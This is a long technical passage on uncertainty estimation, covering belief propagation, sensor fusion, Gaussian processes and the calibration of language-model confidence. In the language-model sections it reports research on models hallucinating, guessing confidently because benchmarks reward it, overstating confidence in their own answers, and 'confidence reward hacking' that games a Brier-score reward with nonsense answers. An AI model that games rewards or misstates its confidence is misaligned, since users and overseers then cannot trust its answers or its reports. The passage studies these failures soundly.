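They suggest using convergence to check whether the method suits a problem. A failure to converge is a good reason to reject the method, since oscillating probabilities are useless. But in the example of the three fields, the messages converge smoothly to 0.96 when the answer is 0.80, so an engineer still needs to compare the results with exact inference on smaller networks or test them on simulated cases.

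### Correcting for the loops

Mooij and Kappen's correction temporarily removes a variable and all its links, which breaks every loop through it. The program estimates how the variable's neighbours depend on one another without it, then puts the variable back. In the example, removing A leaves only the link between B and C, so the method recovers the exact 0.80. On larger networks, Mooij and Kappen found that the corrected error was often about the square of the original, so an error of 0.1 would become 0.01. The computation becomes impractical if a variable has many neighbours.

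Circular belief propagation keeps the simple messages but adjusts their strength. In the ordinary method, B subtracts A's message from what it sends back to A. The circular version subtracts an adjustable multiple of A's message and rescales the log-odds at each variable to counter amplification. In the three fields, multiplying the log-odds by 0.71 at every step brings A back to 0.80 but lowers B to 0.73, below the exact 0.79. Because one factor cannot correct both, Bouttier and colleagues fit separate factors for every variable and link.

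They tested the method on random networks of nine yes-or-no variables, with 200 training examples and 100 test examples per network. Ordinary belief propagation failed on some networks once each pair of variables had a 30% chance of being linked, while the circular version stayed close to the exact answers even when every pair was linked. Mooij and Kappen's correction was more accurate than the circular version on sparse networks and about as accurate on dense ones.

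Bouttier and colleagues also prove that, for any network of the type they tested, some choice of factors makes the messages converge whatever the evidence. But convergence alone is easy to achieve, because every probability approaches 50% as the factors approach zero. Accurate probabilities require training on exact answers, which is feasible only for small or sparse networks, and factors trained for one network do not carry over to another. A second training method needs no exact answers but is less accurate. Bouttier and colleagues used it to restore noisy images with 784 pixels, and evaluated the results by comparing the images rather than the probabilities.

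### Estimates that share past data

Networks of sensors can create the same kind of loop. Suppose two ships estimate the position of a buoy along one line, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1 m². Correctly merging the estimates reduces the variance to 0.5 m². If the ships then exchange their merged estimates and combine them as if they were independent, the calculated variance falls to 0.25 m², although nobody has taken another measurement. After nine exchanges, each ship reports a standard deviation of 3 cm, but the actual figure is still 71 cm.

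*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) mentions the same risk when robots reuse earlier maps, since a map and a new estimate may rest on the same observations. A program could avoid double counting by tracking the covariance between every pair of estimates. But *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie, 2025) points out that this requires either a central computer or reliable communication among all the sensors.

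A single robot can also become too certain while it maps its surroundings. Its sensors measure where landmarks are relative to the robot, so rotating the robot and the whole map together would leave every measurement unchanged. The measurements therefore contain no information about the robot's absolute heading. The standard filter replaces the curved relation between position and measurement with a straight line through its current estimate. The line's slope changes as the estimate moves, and lines with different slopes together appear to determine the heading. Julier and Uhlmann proved in 2001 that such a filter can become overconfident even if the robot stands still. One remedy is to keep calculating the slopes at the first estimate of each landmark, so that the lines together no longer appear to determine the heading.

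### Covariance intersection

When nobody knows how strongly two estimates are correlated, covariance intersection offers a safe way to merge them. If the estimates are x_A and x_B, with covariance matrices P_A and P_B, the merged estimate x and its covariance P are

P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x = P[ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the engineer usually chooses it to minimise the total variance or the determinant of P. The weights on the two inverse covariances add up to 1, so evidence that appears in both estimates counts only once. Merging the estimates as if they were independent would give each inverse covariance a weight of 1 and count that evidence twice.

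When two estimates of the same quantity each have variance 1, the merged variance is 1 for any ω. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses this case to show that the rule gives no gain in precision when the correlation is unknown. This caution is justified because the average of the two estimates has variance (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, and this variance reaches 1 if the errors are identical. But if the errors are independent, the true variance is 0.5, and the reported interval is 41% wider than necessary.

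The rule is more useful when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one ship's estimate of the buoy's position has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other ship's estimate has the reverse. With ω = ½, the merged estimate has a variance of 1.8 in each direction, for a total of 3.6. The total is 10 for either ship's estimate alone, and would be 1.8 if the two were merged as independent.

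Trumpf and colleagues extend an earlier proof that covariance intersection is optimal among linear, unbiased rules that never understate the error, whatever the correlation between the estimates. The guarantee against understating the error holds only if neither original estimate understates its own. If both ships report a standard deviation of 3 cm when the true value is 71 cm, covariance intersection will also give 3 cm.

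An engineer can do better only by learning something about the correlation. *State Estimation* (2026) criticises the basic rule for ignoring independent information. Split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), separates the part of each error known to be independent from the part that may be shared. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, split equally between these parts, averaging them reduces the independent part from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the possibly shared part at 0.5 or less. The engineer can then safely report a variance of 0.75.

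### Sparse Gaussian processes and observations nobody made

A Gaussian process is a model of an unknown function, such as the temperature along a road, in which the values at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel, k, gives the covariance between the values at any two points. This covariance usually falls as the points get farther apart. Exact inference with n observations requires solving equations with an n × n matrix, so the computation grows with the cube of n. For 1.8 million observations, the matrix would have over three trillion entries.

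Sparse Gaussian processes reduce computation by summarising the data through the function's values at a few inducing points. Problems arise when an inducing point lies away from the data. Suppose the temperature at every point on the road, measured relative to the seasonal average, has a prior mean of 0 °C and a prior variance of 1. A sensor at one spot takes 100 readings that average 1 °C, with a noise variance of 1. The only inducing point is farther along the road, where the temperature has a correlation of 0.5 with the temperature at the sensor.

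At the inducing point, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.50 °C and a standard deviation of 0.87 °C. The standard sparse approximation has a mean of 1.92 °C and a standard deviation of 0.20 °C. Its 95% interval contains about 10% of the exact posterior's probability.

The approximation assumes that the temperature at the sensor is always exactly half that at the inducing point, where nobody has taken a measurement. It therefore counts each reading as a separate observation of the inducing point. But all 100 readings share the same unknown difference between the two places, so this is another case of false independence. With more readings, the approximate variance at the inducing point falls towards zero, while the exact variance never drops below 0.75.

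Placing the inducing point at the sensor would make the approximation exact, and programs usually adjust the locations during training. But a few hundred points cannot cover an input space with many dimensions. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows this problem in a fitted example. The widely used stochastic variational method (SVGP) had almost no posterior variance at an inducing point far from the data, and it treated nearly all deviations from its curve as measurement noise.

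### Adding uncertainty for computation not done

Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, treat unfinished computation as a source of uncertainty, like missing data. Their program starts from the prior. At each step, it takes a weighted sum of what its current estimate leaves unexplained in the data and updates on the result. After any number of steps, the variance at a point x is

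k(x, x) − k(x, X) C k(X, x) = exact posterior variance + computational variance

where X stands for the locations of the observations and C is the part of the inverse matrix that the program has worked out so far. The program never needs to calculate the two terms on the right separately. The computational variance shrinks with each step and reaches zero after at most n steps.

If the program has used only 25 of the 100 readings, for example, the variance at the sensor is 1/26, or 0.038. The exact variance is 1/101, or 0.010, so the computational variance is 0.028. The program would have reached the exact answer in one step if that step had used the sum of all 100 readings. The version based on inducing points does this here, even with the badly placed point, because it weights the readings equally. It gives the correct 0.50 °C and 0.87 °C at the inducing point.

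The method is safer because, when the weights are fixed in advance, it gives the exact posterior given the sums. It can lose information from the data but not add any, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, its variance is never below that of the exact Gaussian process.

Wenger and colleagues also prove that, at any point without an observation, the combined variance plus the noise variance equals the largest possible squared error for functions whose size is at most 1. Size here means a norm set by the kernel, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel predicts. For a function of size 5, the largest possible error is five times as large, and an engineer rarely knows the size of the true function. The theorem also does not protect against misspecification, because a wrong kernel can make even the exact posterior overconfident.

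On datasets with about 5,000 to 57,000 training cases, Wenger and colleagues' 2022 method predicted better than SVGP with the same inducing points. They had tuned the kernel for SVGP, which gave SVGP one advantage. But their own method used far more computation, which grew with the square of the number of cases rather than in proportion to it.

The 2024 version reduces the growth to linear by dividing the data into separate blocks and learning one weighted sum for each. It also learns the kernel. The table shows its mean log score on test data, where lower is better. The score can be negative because it uses probability densities for continuous quantities.

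| Dataset | Training cases | SVGP | Computation-aware, 2024 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | 5,288 | −2.858 | −3.449 | −3.645 |
| Bike | 15,642 | −2.256 | −2.438 | −3.472 |
| Protein | 41,157 | 0.851 | 0.829 | Not run |
| KEGGu | 57,248 | −0.710 | −0.694 | Not run |
| Road | 391,387 | 0.149 | −0.291 | Not run |
| Power | 1,844,352 | −2.104 | −2.103 | Not run |

The new method was clearly better than SVGP on Parkinsons, Bike and Road, and close to it on the others. An older sparse method beat both on Bike, with a score of −3.017. Training the new method on the largest dataset took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, compared with about five for SVGP.

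Better log scores may come from better predictions as well as better uncertainty. The direct evidence on uncertainty is a coverage test on Power, where the new method's 95% intervals came closer to 95% coverage than SVGP's. Wenger and colleagues suspect that SVGP's intervals were too narrow, but they plotted only the size of the coverage error, which does not show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide. The new method works only for regression with Gaussian noise.

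Its guarantee against overconfidence applies to a fixed kernel, not to one learned from the same data. A variance that is never too small compared with the exact one can still be much too large. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, describe the most common version as sometimes "dramatically" conservative. That version chooses its weighted sums by conjugate gradients, a fast method of solving linear equations that uses the readings to choose each new sum. This improves the estimate quickly, but the variance formula assumes that the choice didn't depend on the readings, so the variance doesn't reflect how much the choice improved the estimate. *Affine Tracing* (2026) also describes this combination of fast convergence and poor calibration.

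Hegde and colleagues prove that a computation-aware Gaussian process is calibrated, on average over the prior, if its equation solver is calibrated and the solver's estimate is a linear function of the readings plus a constant. They build such a version from Gauss–Seidel iteration, an older method that updates one unknown at a time. It outperformed the other computation-aware versions when run for only a few steps, and it is most efficient when the engineer needs predictions at only a few points. The theorem does not cover the 2024 method, which learns its weights from the readings.

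## Getting a probability out of a language model

A Bayesian model defines a posterior, even when a program can only approximate it, whereas a language model defines a distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. To get a probability that a language model's answer is right, someone can read the token probabilities, ask the same question repeatedly and count matching answers, or ask the model for a number. The results often differ, partly because they are probabilities of different events.

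### Token probabilities, repeated samples and verbalised confidence

Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can stand in for the probability that B is right, because the letters cover all the possible answers. In free text, the same answer can be worded in several ways, and its probability is split among them. If a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model gives "1932" a probability of 40% and "In 1932" 35%, it gives the year a total of 75%. Long answers also get low probabilities whether or not they are true, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. Twenty tokens with a probability of 95% each have a joint probability of only 36%. A method called P(True) avoids both problems by showing the model an answer, asking whether it is correct and using the probability of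 the token "true".

Repeated sampling handles differences in wording better, because the engineer can group answers that mean the same thing. She then estimates the probability that the model repeats its answer. If ten samples out of ten give 1932, the 95% lower bound on that probability is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74, because a model that gave this answer less often would produce ten matches out of ten less than 5% of the time. Raising the bound to 0.95 takes 59 samples that all match.

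Matching samples don't prove when the bridge opened, no matter how many there are. A model that learned the wrong year from a widely copied web page may repeat it every time. The samples all come from the same weights, so treating ten of them as independent evidence would be another case of double counting. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At zero, the samples almost always match because the setting removes nearly all the randomness.

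Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes out as part of its answer. It is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, which is what the user cares about. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, and learning to predict other people's text doesn't teach a model how often its own answers are right.

The meaning of the number also depends on when the model writes it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning from confidence after it. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts, it should state 60%. After writing a solution, it should adjust that number if a check failed or another method confirmed the result. A model that could always tell whether its solution was correct would state 100% after the six correct solutions and 0% after the other four. Both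 sets of estimates are calibrated, but only the later ones separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibrated text prediction still produces false statements

Pretraining teaches a model to predict a huge collection of text by minimising the log score. Because the log score is a proper scoring rule, pretraining pushes token probabilities towards calibration, but it does not make the resulting text true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an early proof of this, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it. "Hallucination" here means a plausible false statement.

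The newer proof turns the model into a classifier. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and tests the labels on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. If V is the number of valid statements, then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the threshold. If δ were large, simply rescaling the probabilities of those statements would improve the log score, so training tends to make it small.

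If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a calibrated model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore labels every date false and is wrong on half of the test. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

The token probabilities in this example express the model's uncertainty accurately, but the reader sees only a sentence such as "She was born on 7 March". Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of this work, rejects the conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model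 can decline to answer. A pretrained model has to learn to do so in a later stage of training.

### How post-training sharpens probabilities

That later stage is post-training, in which developers turn the text predictor into an assistant with example answers and rewards. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. The best possible result is

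new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is 1 higher because raters prefer it, and β is 0.5. The odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so its probability becomes 0.92. If that answer is still right only 60% of the time, its token probability is now 32 percentage points too high.

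A reward for correctness alone has the same effect. If the two answers are right 60% and 40% of the time, their average rewards differ by 0.2, and a β of 0.1 again gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.92. Favoring that answer increases the average reward, because always choosing it is right 60% of the time, while choosing each answer as often as it is right succeeds only 52% of the time. After such training, a token probability describes a policy for answering more than a belief about the answer.

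The best-known early example is in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023), where the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-training made its calibration much worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same in six newer models with published weights, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table shows the ECE averaged over the six models.

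| Source of the confidence | Pretrained | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Phrase chosen from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Accuracy rose by about five percentage points at the same time. Post-training caused about 13 of the 16 points of extra error in the letter probabilities, and the chat format caused the rest.

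The first row isn't directly comparable with the others. Its numbers are consistent with scoring only the model's chosen answer, although the paper describes them as covering all four options. Gemma 3 4B, for example, was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42, which is what it would get if it had been certain of every answer. For the other rows, the researchers asked about each option separately. A model that gave all four options 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, so 0.61 is very poor. Percentages this far off must add up to well over 100% for a typical question, and a Dutch-book test would also catch that.

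Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Their test differs in an important way from that of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who also asked about answers the model would not have chosen.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared predictions read from the intermediate layers of the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When the two versions gave the same answer, these predictions were almost identical, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. This is what we would expect from the calculation above. When the answers differed, the two versions diverged sharply at one intermediate layer, so sharpening is not the only effect of post-training.

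### More confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. The gap varied a lot between models. With stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and less than two for Llama 3.1 70B.

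An engineer can use this by presenting the model's answer as if the user had suggested it. In the experiment, doing so lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. However, three quarters of the test answers were wrong by design, so almost anything that reduced confidence would have lowered the ECE. The benefit could be smaller for answers the model chooses itself, which are right more often.

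### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Post-training methods differ in how they affect confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on the same mathematics problems with a different method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy correct solutions by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and the larger model supplied a target for every token.

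The researchers measured confidence by how sharply the next-token distribution was concentrated on a few tokens. This measure is a score, not a probability, so the experiment tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether it is calibrated. They used the score before the reasoning to predict which problems the model would solve, during it to stop unpromising attempts, and afterwards to choose among finished solutions.

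The first column of numbers below gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a solved problem received higher confidence than an unsolved one (0.5 is chance). The other columns compare a majority vote among all solutions with a vote among the most confident 10%. All figures are averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
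|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the version trained by reinforcement learning was more confident about problems it went on to fail. After reasoning, it was the only trained version whose confidence helped to choose an answer. During reasoning, the fine-tuned version did best on the hardest problems. Stopping low-confidence attempts until only 30% of the tokens remained raised the fine-tuned version's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 18.8% to 26.9%. The same method raised the reinforcement learning version's accuracy from 21.6% to 22.9%.

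Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to where in a solution the model's confidence is informative. In models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence becomes informative only after the model has committed to an approach. In distilled models, it is informative early but can later reverse, so that wrong solutions get higher confidence than right ones. Averaging over the whole solution mixes the informative parts with the rest.

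These rankings come from one small model and one subject. More than half of the gain from confident voting came from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Still, the experiment is good evidence that engineers should retest a confidence score before using it with a different training method.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests reward it. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Whatever the model believes, abstaining is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. Developers who choose between models by these scores will therefore favour the ones that guess.

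Their remedy is to announce a penalty for wrong answers as part of each question. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, the expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. Stating the penalty matters, because otherwise a model can't know whether the test calls for caution or for its best guess.

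Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the incentive on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a check to four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares below follow from the scores with and without a one-point penalty, and are accurate to about a percentage point.

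| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but accuracy fell for all four models, so they would have dropped on an ordinary leaderboard.

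The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that accuracy scores would penalise a useful safeguard, but not that developers have rejected such safeguards for that reason, or how much of the guessing would disappear under different grading.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. If the grader looks only at the answer, a model could give its best guess, say it is only 10% sure, and still get the point. Ordinary grading therefore rewards neither honest nor exaggerated confidence. A more direct cause of exaggeration may be the reward models that stand in for human raters. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that these models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct.

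Another objection is practical, and Kalai and colleagues accept it. Users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains sensibly when told the penalty might still guess in everyday use. A test that allows only right, wrong and "I don't know" also gives no credit for a suitably hedged answer.

### Rewards that make honest confidence optimal

Another approach is to reward the stated number itself. Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model should write an answer and a confidence c, and receive

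reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the usual point for correctness minus the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)², so the best confidence is the honest one, as with the Brier score alone. With p = 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. The first term grows with p, so the model also gains by finding better answers.

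The reward needs the point for correctness because, with the Brier score alone, an honest model that is 50% sure loses 0.25 on average, while one that deliberately writes nonsense and states 0% loses nothing. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can return if the scoring term is weighted too heavily. If the Brier score counts double, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12, while nonsense at 0% gets 0. The ordinary log score has this problem at any weight, although it is proper. Damani and colleagues had seen no clear hacking in practice, but Tan and colleagues report that it occurred on some questions in realistic datasets when the reward allowed it.

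Tan and colleagues also prove that safe rewards of this kind are closely related to the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t at random after the model has stated c, and counts the answer only if c is above t. A counted answer earns one point if it is right and loses t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong. If t has density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common, the average reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, the same as the reward of Damani and colleagues.

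Other densities give rewards whose expected value is also highest when the model states the true probability, but which penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. One such reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward nearly three times as much as stating 0.5. In experiments on mathematics and reading questions, models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less. A developer who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence can choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

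When a model states its confidence also matters. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state one confidence number before reasoning and another afterwards. They rewarded the first for matching the share of attempts that solved the problem, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was right. Using the share for both would teach a model that solves a problem six times in ten to state 60% after right and wrong answers alike. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the two-number method had less than half the ECE of the best single-number method on a set of mathematics problems, with accuracy within 2.1 points of the best. It also had the lowest ECE on two sets of questions unlike those used in training.

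### Confidence that collapses to a few values

A training objective whose optimum is honest confidence helps only if training can reach that optimum. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three small reasoning models before any confidence training. Each model nearly always stated one of a few high confidence values, whether its answer was right or wrong, and stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one in 20 answers.

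They then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with the reward of Damani and colleagues. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had changed how often it gave each of a few common confidence values until their average was about right, but it had not learned which answers were more likely to be wrong. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

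This happens because reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model already tries. The push towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 30% once. The honest value, 30%, gets a much higher reward, but the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often.

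Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of fine-tuning first. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 40% were right, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2, so the targets average 0.4 across the 50 answers. They then train on equal numbers of examples for every target value so that the model learns to write low numbers. Starting from the fine-tuned model improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks and five reward methods, with similar accuracy.

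Confidence training can improve resolution. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to rate its own reports on medical images. Before training, reports rated at least 8 and those rated 10 had the same average factual correctness, 0.447. After training, the averages were 0.560 and 0.642, respectively. The 0.642 average is uncertain because the trained model gave a 10 to only 53 reports, compared with 1,379 before, but a hospital could at least use the ratings to decide which reports to check first.

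### What tests of frontier models measure

Developers of the most capable models often test factual confidence by letting the model abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite one such measure, the "net score" in the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). It gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure. They also cite a comparison on SimpleQA from OpenAI's system cards. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, but it still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

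Abstention can also reveal overconfidence at other thresholds. In their SimpleQA test, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to answer only above a stated confidence. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Fewer than 90% of their answers were therefore right when they were told to answer only if more than 90% confident. With the two-answer check, the scores improved at every threshold. The researchers tested 2025 models at default settings, so the results are weak evidence of how the four compare.

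RadLE 2.0 is an independent test with newer models and harder questions. Researchers at Ashoka University in India gave 200 radiology cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the method. Each model names a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know" for zero points. A right answer with high confidence earns full points, and a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number.

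The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of a possible 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying cases to hand over to a person. Many of the other models, especially those with published weights and those built for medicine, attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to the research team, several would have scored much better by abstaining more.

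Accuracy has improved quickly. On the first version of the test, the best model scored about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. On the second version, accuracy is now close to that of the radiologists, and much of the remaining gap in points comes from confident errors.

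The scoring rule limits what RadLE 2.0 can show about calibration, though. If each confidence level sets a number of points that a right answer gains and a wrong answer loses, then an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 times that number on average. Anyone who is 60% sure should therefore claim full confidence, and anyone who is 40% sure should abstain. A high score shows good judgement about which diagnoses are more likely right than wrong, but it doesn't show that a model can tell 60% from 95%, a distinction a doctor needs when deciding whether to order another scan.

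## Making a model cheaper to run

Tests of a model's confidence may not apply to the version people use, because developers often compress large models before deployment to save memory and computation. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, but storing a weight in 4 bits means rounding it to one of 16 levels. Pruning removes individual weights or whole layers, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Developers usually check that compression has barely changed the model's accuracy, but it can still change the model's confidence a lot.

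### How rounding changes confidence but not the answer

A network gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two answers, the higher-scoring one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. Suppose a question has two features, with values 2 and 3, and each answer's score is a weighted sum of them.

| Version | Weights for A | Weights for B | Scores | Gap | Probability of A |
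|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.40 | 3.5 and 2.1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Rounded to the nearest quarter | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 3.0 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Smallest weight removed | 0.85, 0.60 | 0.45, 0 | 3.5 and 0.9 | 2.6 | 93% |

All three versions choose A, so an accuracy test shows no difference between them. Rounding happened to lower the confidence here, but if every rounding error had gone the other way, the gap would have been 2.3 and the confidence 91%.

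Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* that the leading answer stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the top two scores. In the example, half the gap is 0.7, and rounding changed the scores by only 0.5 and 0.4. Small errors can therefore change an answer only when the original model's top scores were close. In those cases the new answer may be the right one, so gains and losses partly cancel in the overall accuracy.

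### Why the highest confidences can shrink

Rounding errors narrow the gap between the leading token and its closest competitor more often than they widen it. An error is as likely to raise the leading token's score as to lower it, but with thousands of possible tokens, at least one competitor's score is likely to rise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, measured this in two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models start with a row of blanks and can fill in several at once. In the study, they filled every blank for which one token had a probability of at least 90%, or the most certain blank if none qualified.

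The researchers quantised the network by rounding both its weights and its intermediate values to 4 bits. With QuaRot, a method that rotates the numbers before rounding them, the gap between LLaDA's top two token scores shrank by 26%. With only two candidate tokens, this lowers a confidence of 90% to 84%, and the original model's confidence must be about 95% for the quantised model's to reach 90%. LLaDA therefore needed up to 13% more passes through the network per response. When the quantised model left a blank that the original would have filled, both models gave the same token the highest score 97.9% of the time.

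Rescaling the scores removed the slowdown and changed accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points. Another method, FlatQuant, increased the number of passes on LLaDA by less than 1%, so the slowdown depends on the method as well as the number of bits. Xu and colleagues compared the quantized model's confidence with the original model's, not with how often its tokens were right. If the original was overconfident, lowering its confidence could have improved its calibration.

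### What a smaller model learns from a larger one

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives the usual objective as minimising the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. The student therefore does best by giving the same probabilities as the teacher, whether or not they match how often the answers are right.

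Suppose the student can't distinguish two equally common kinds of question, and the teacher gives answer A 95% on one kind and 55% on the other. The student matches the teacher best by giving A 75% on both. If the teacher is calibrated on each kind, A is right 75% of the time overall, so the student is calibrated too, though with less resolution. If the teacher is overconfident, the student inherits the error.

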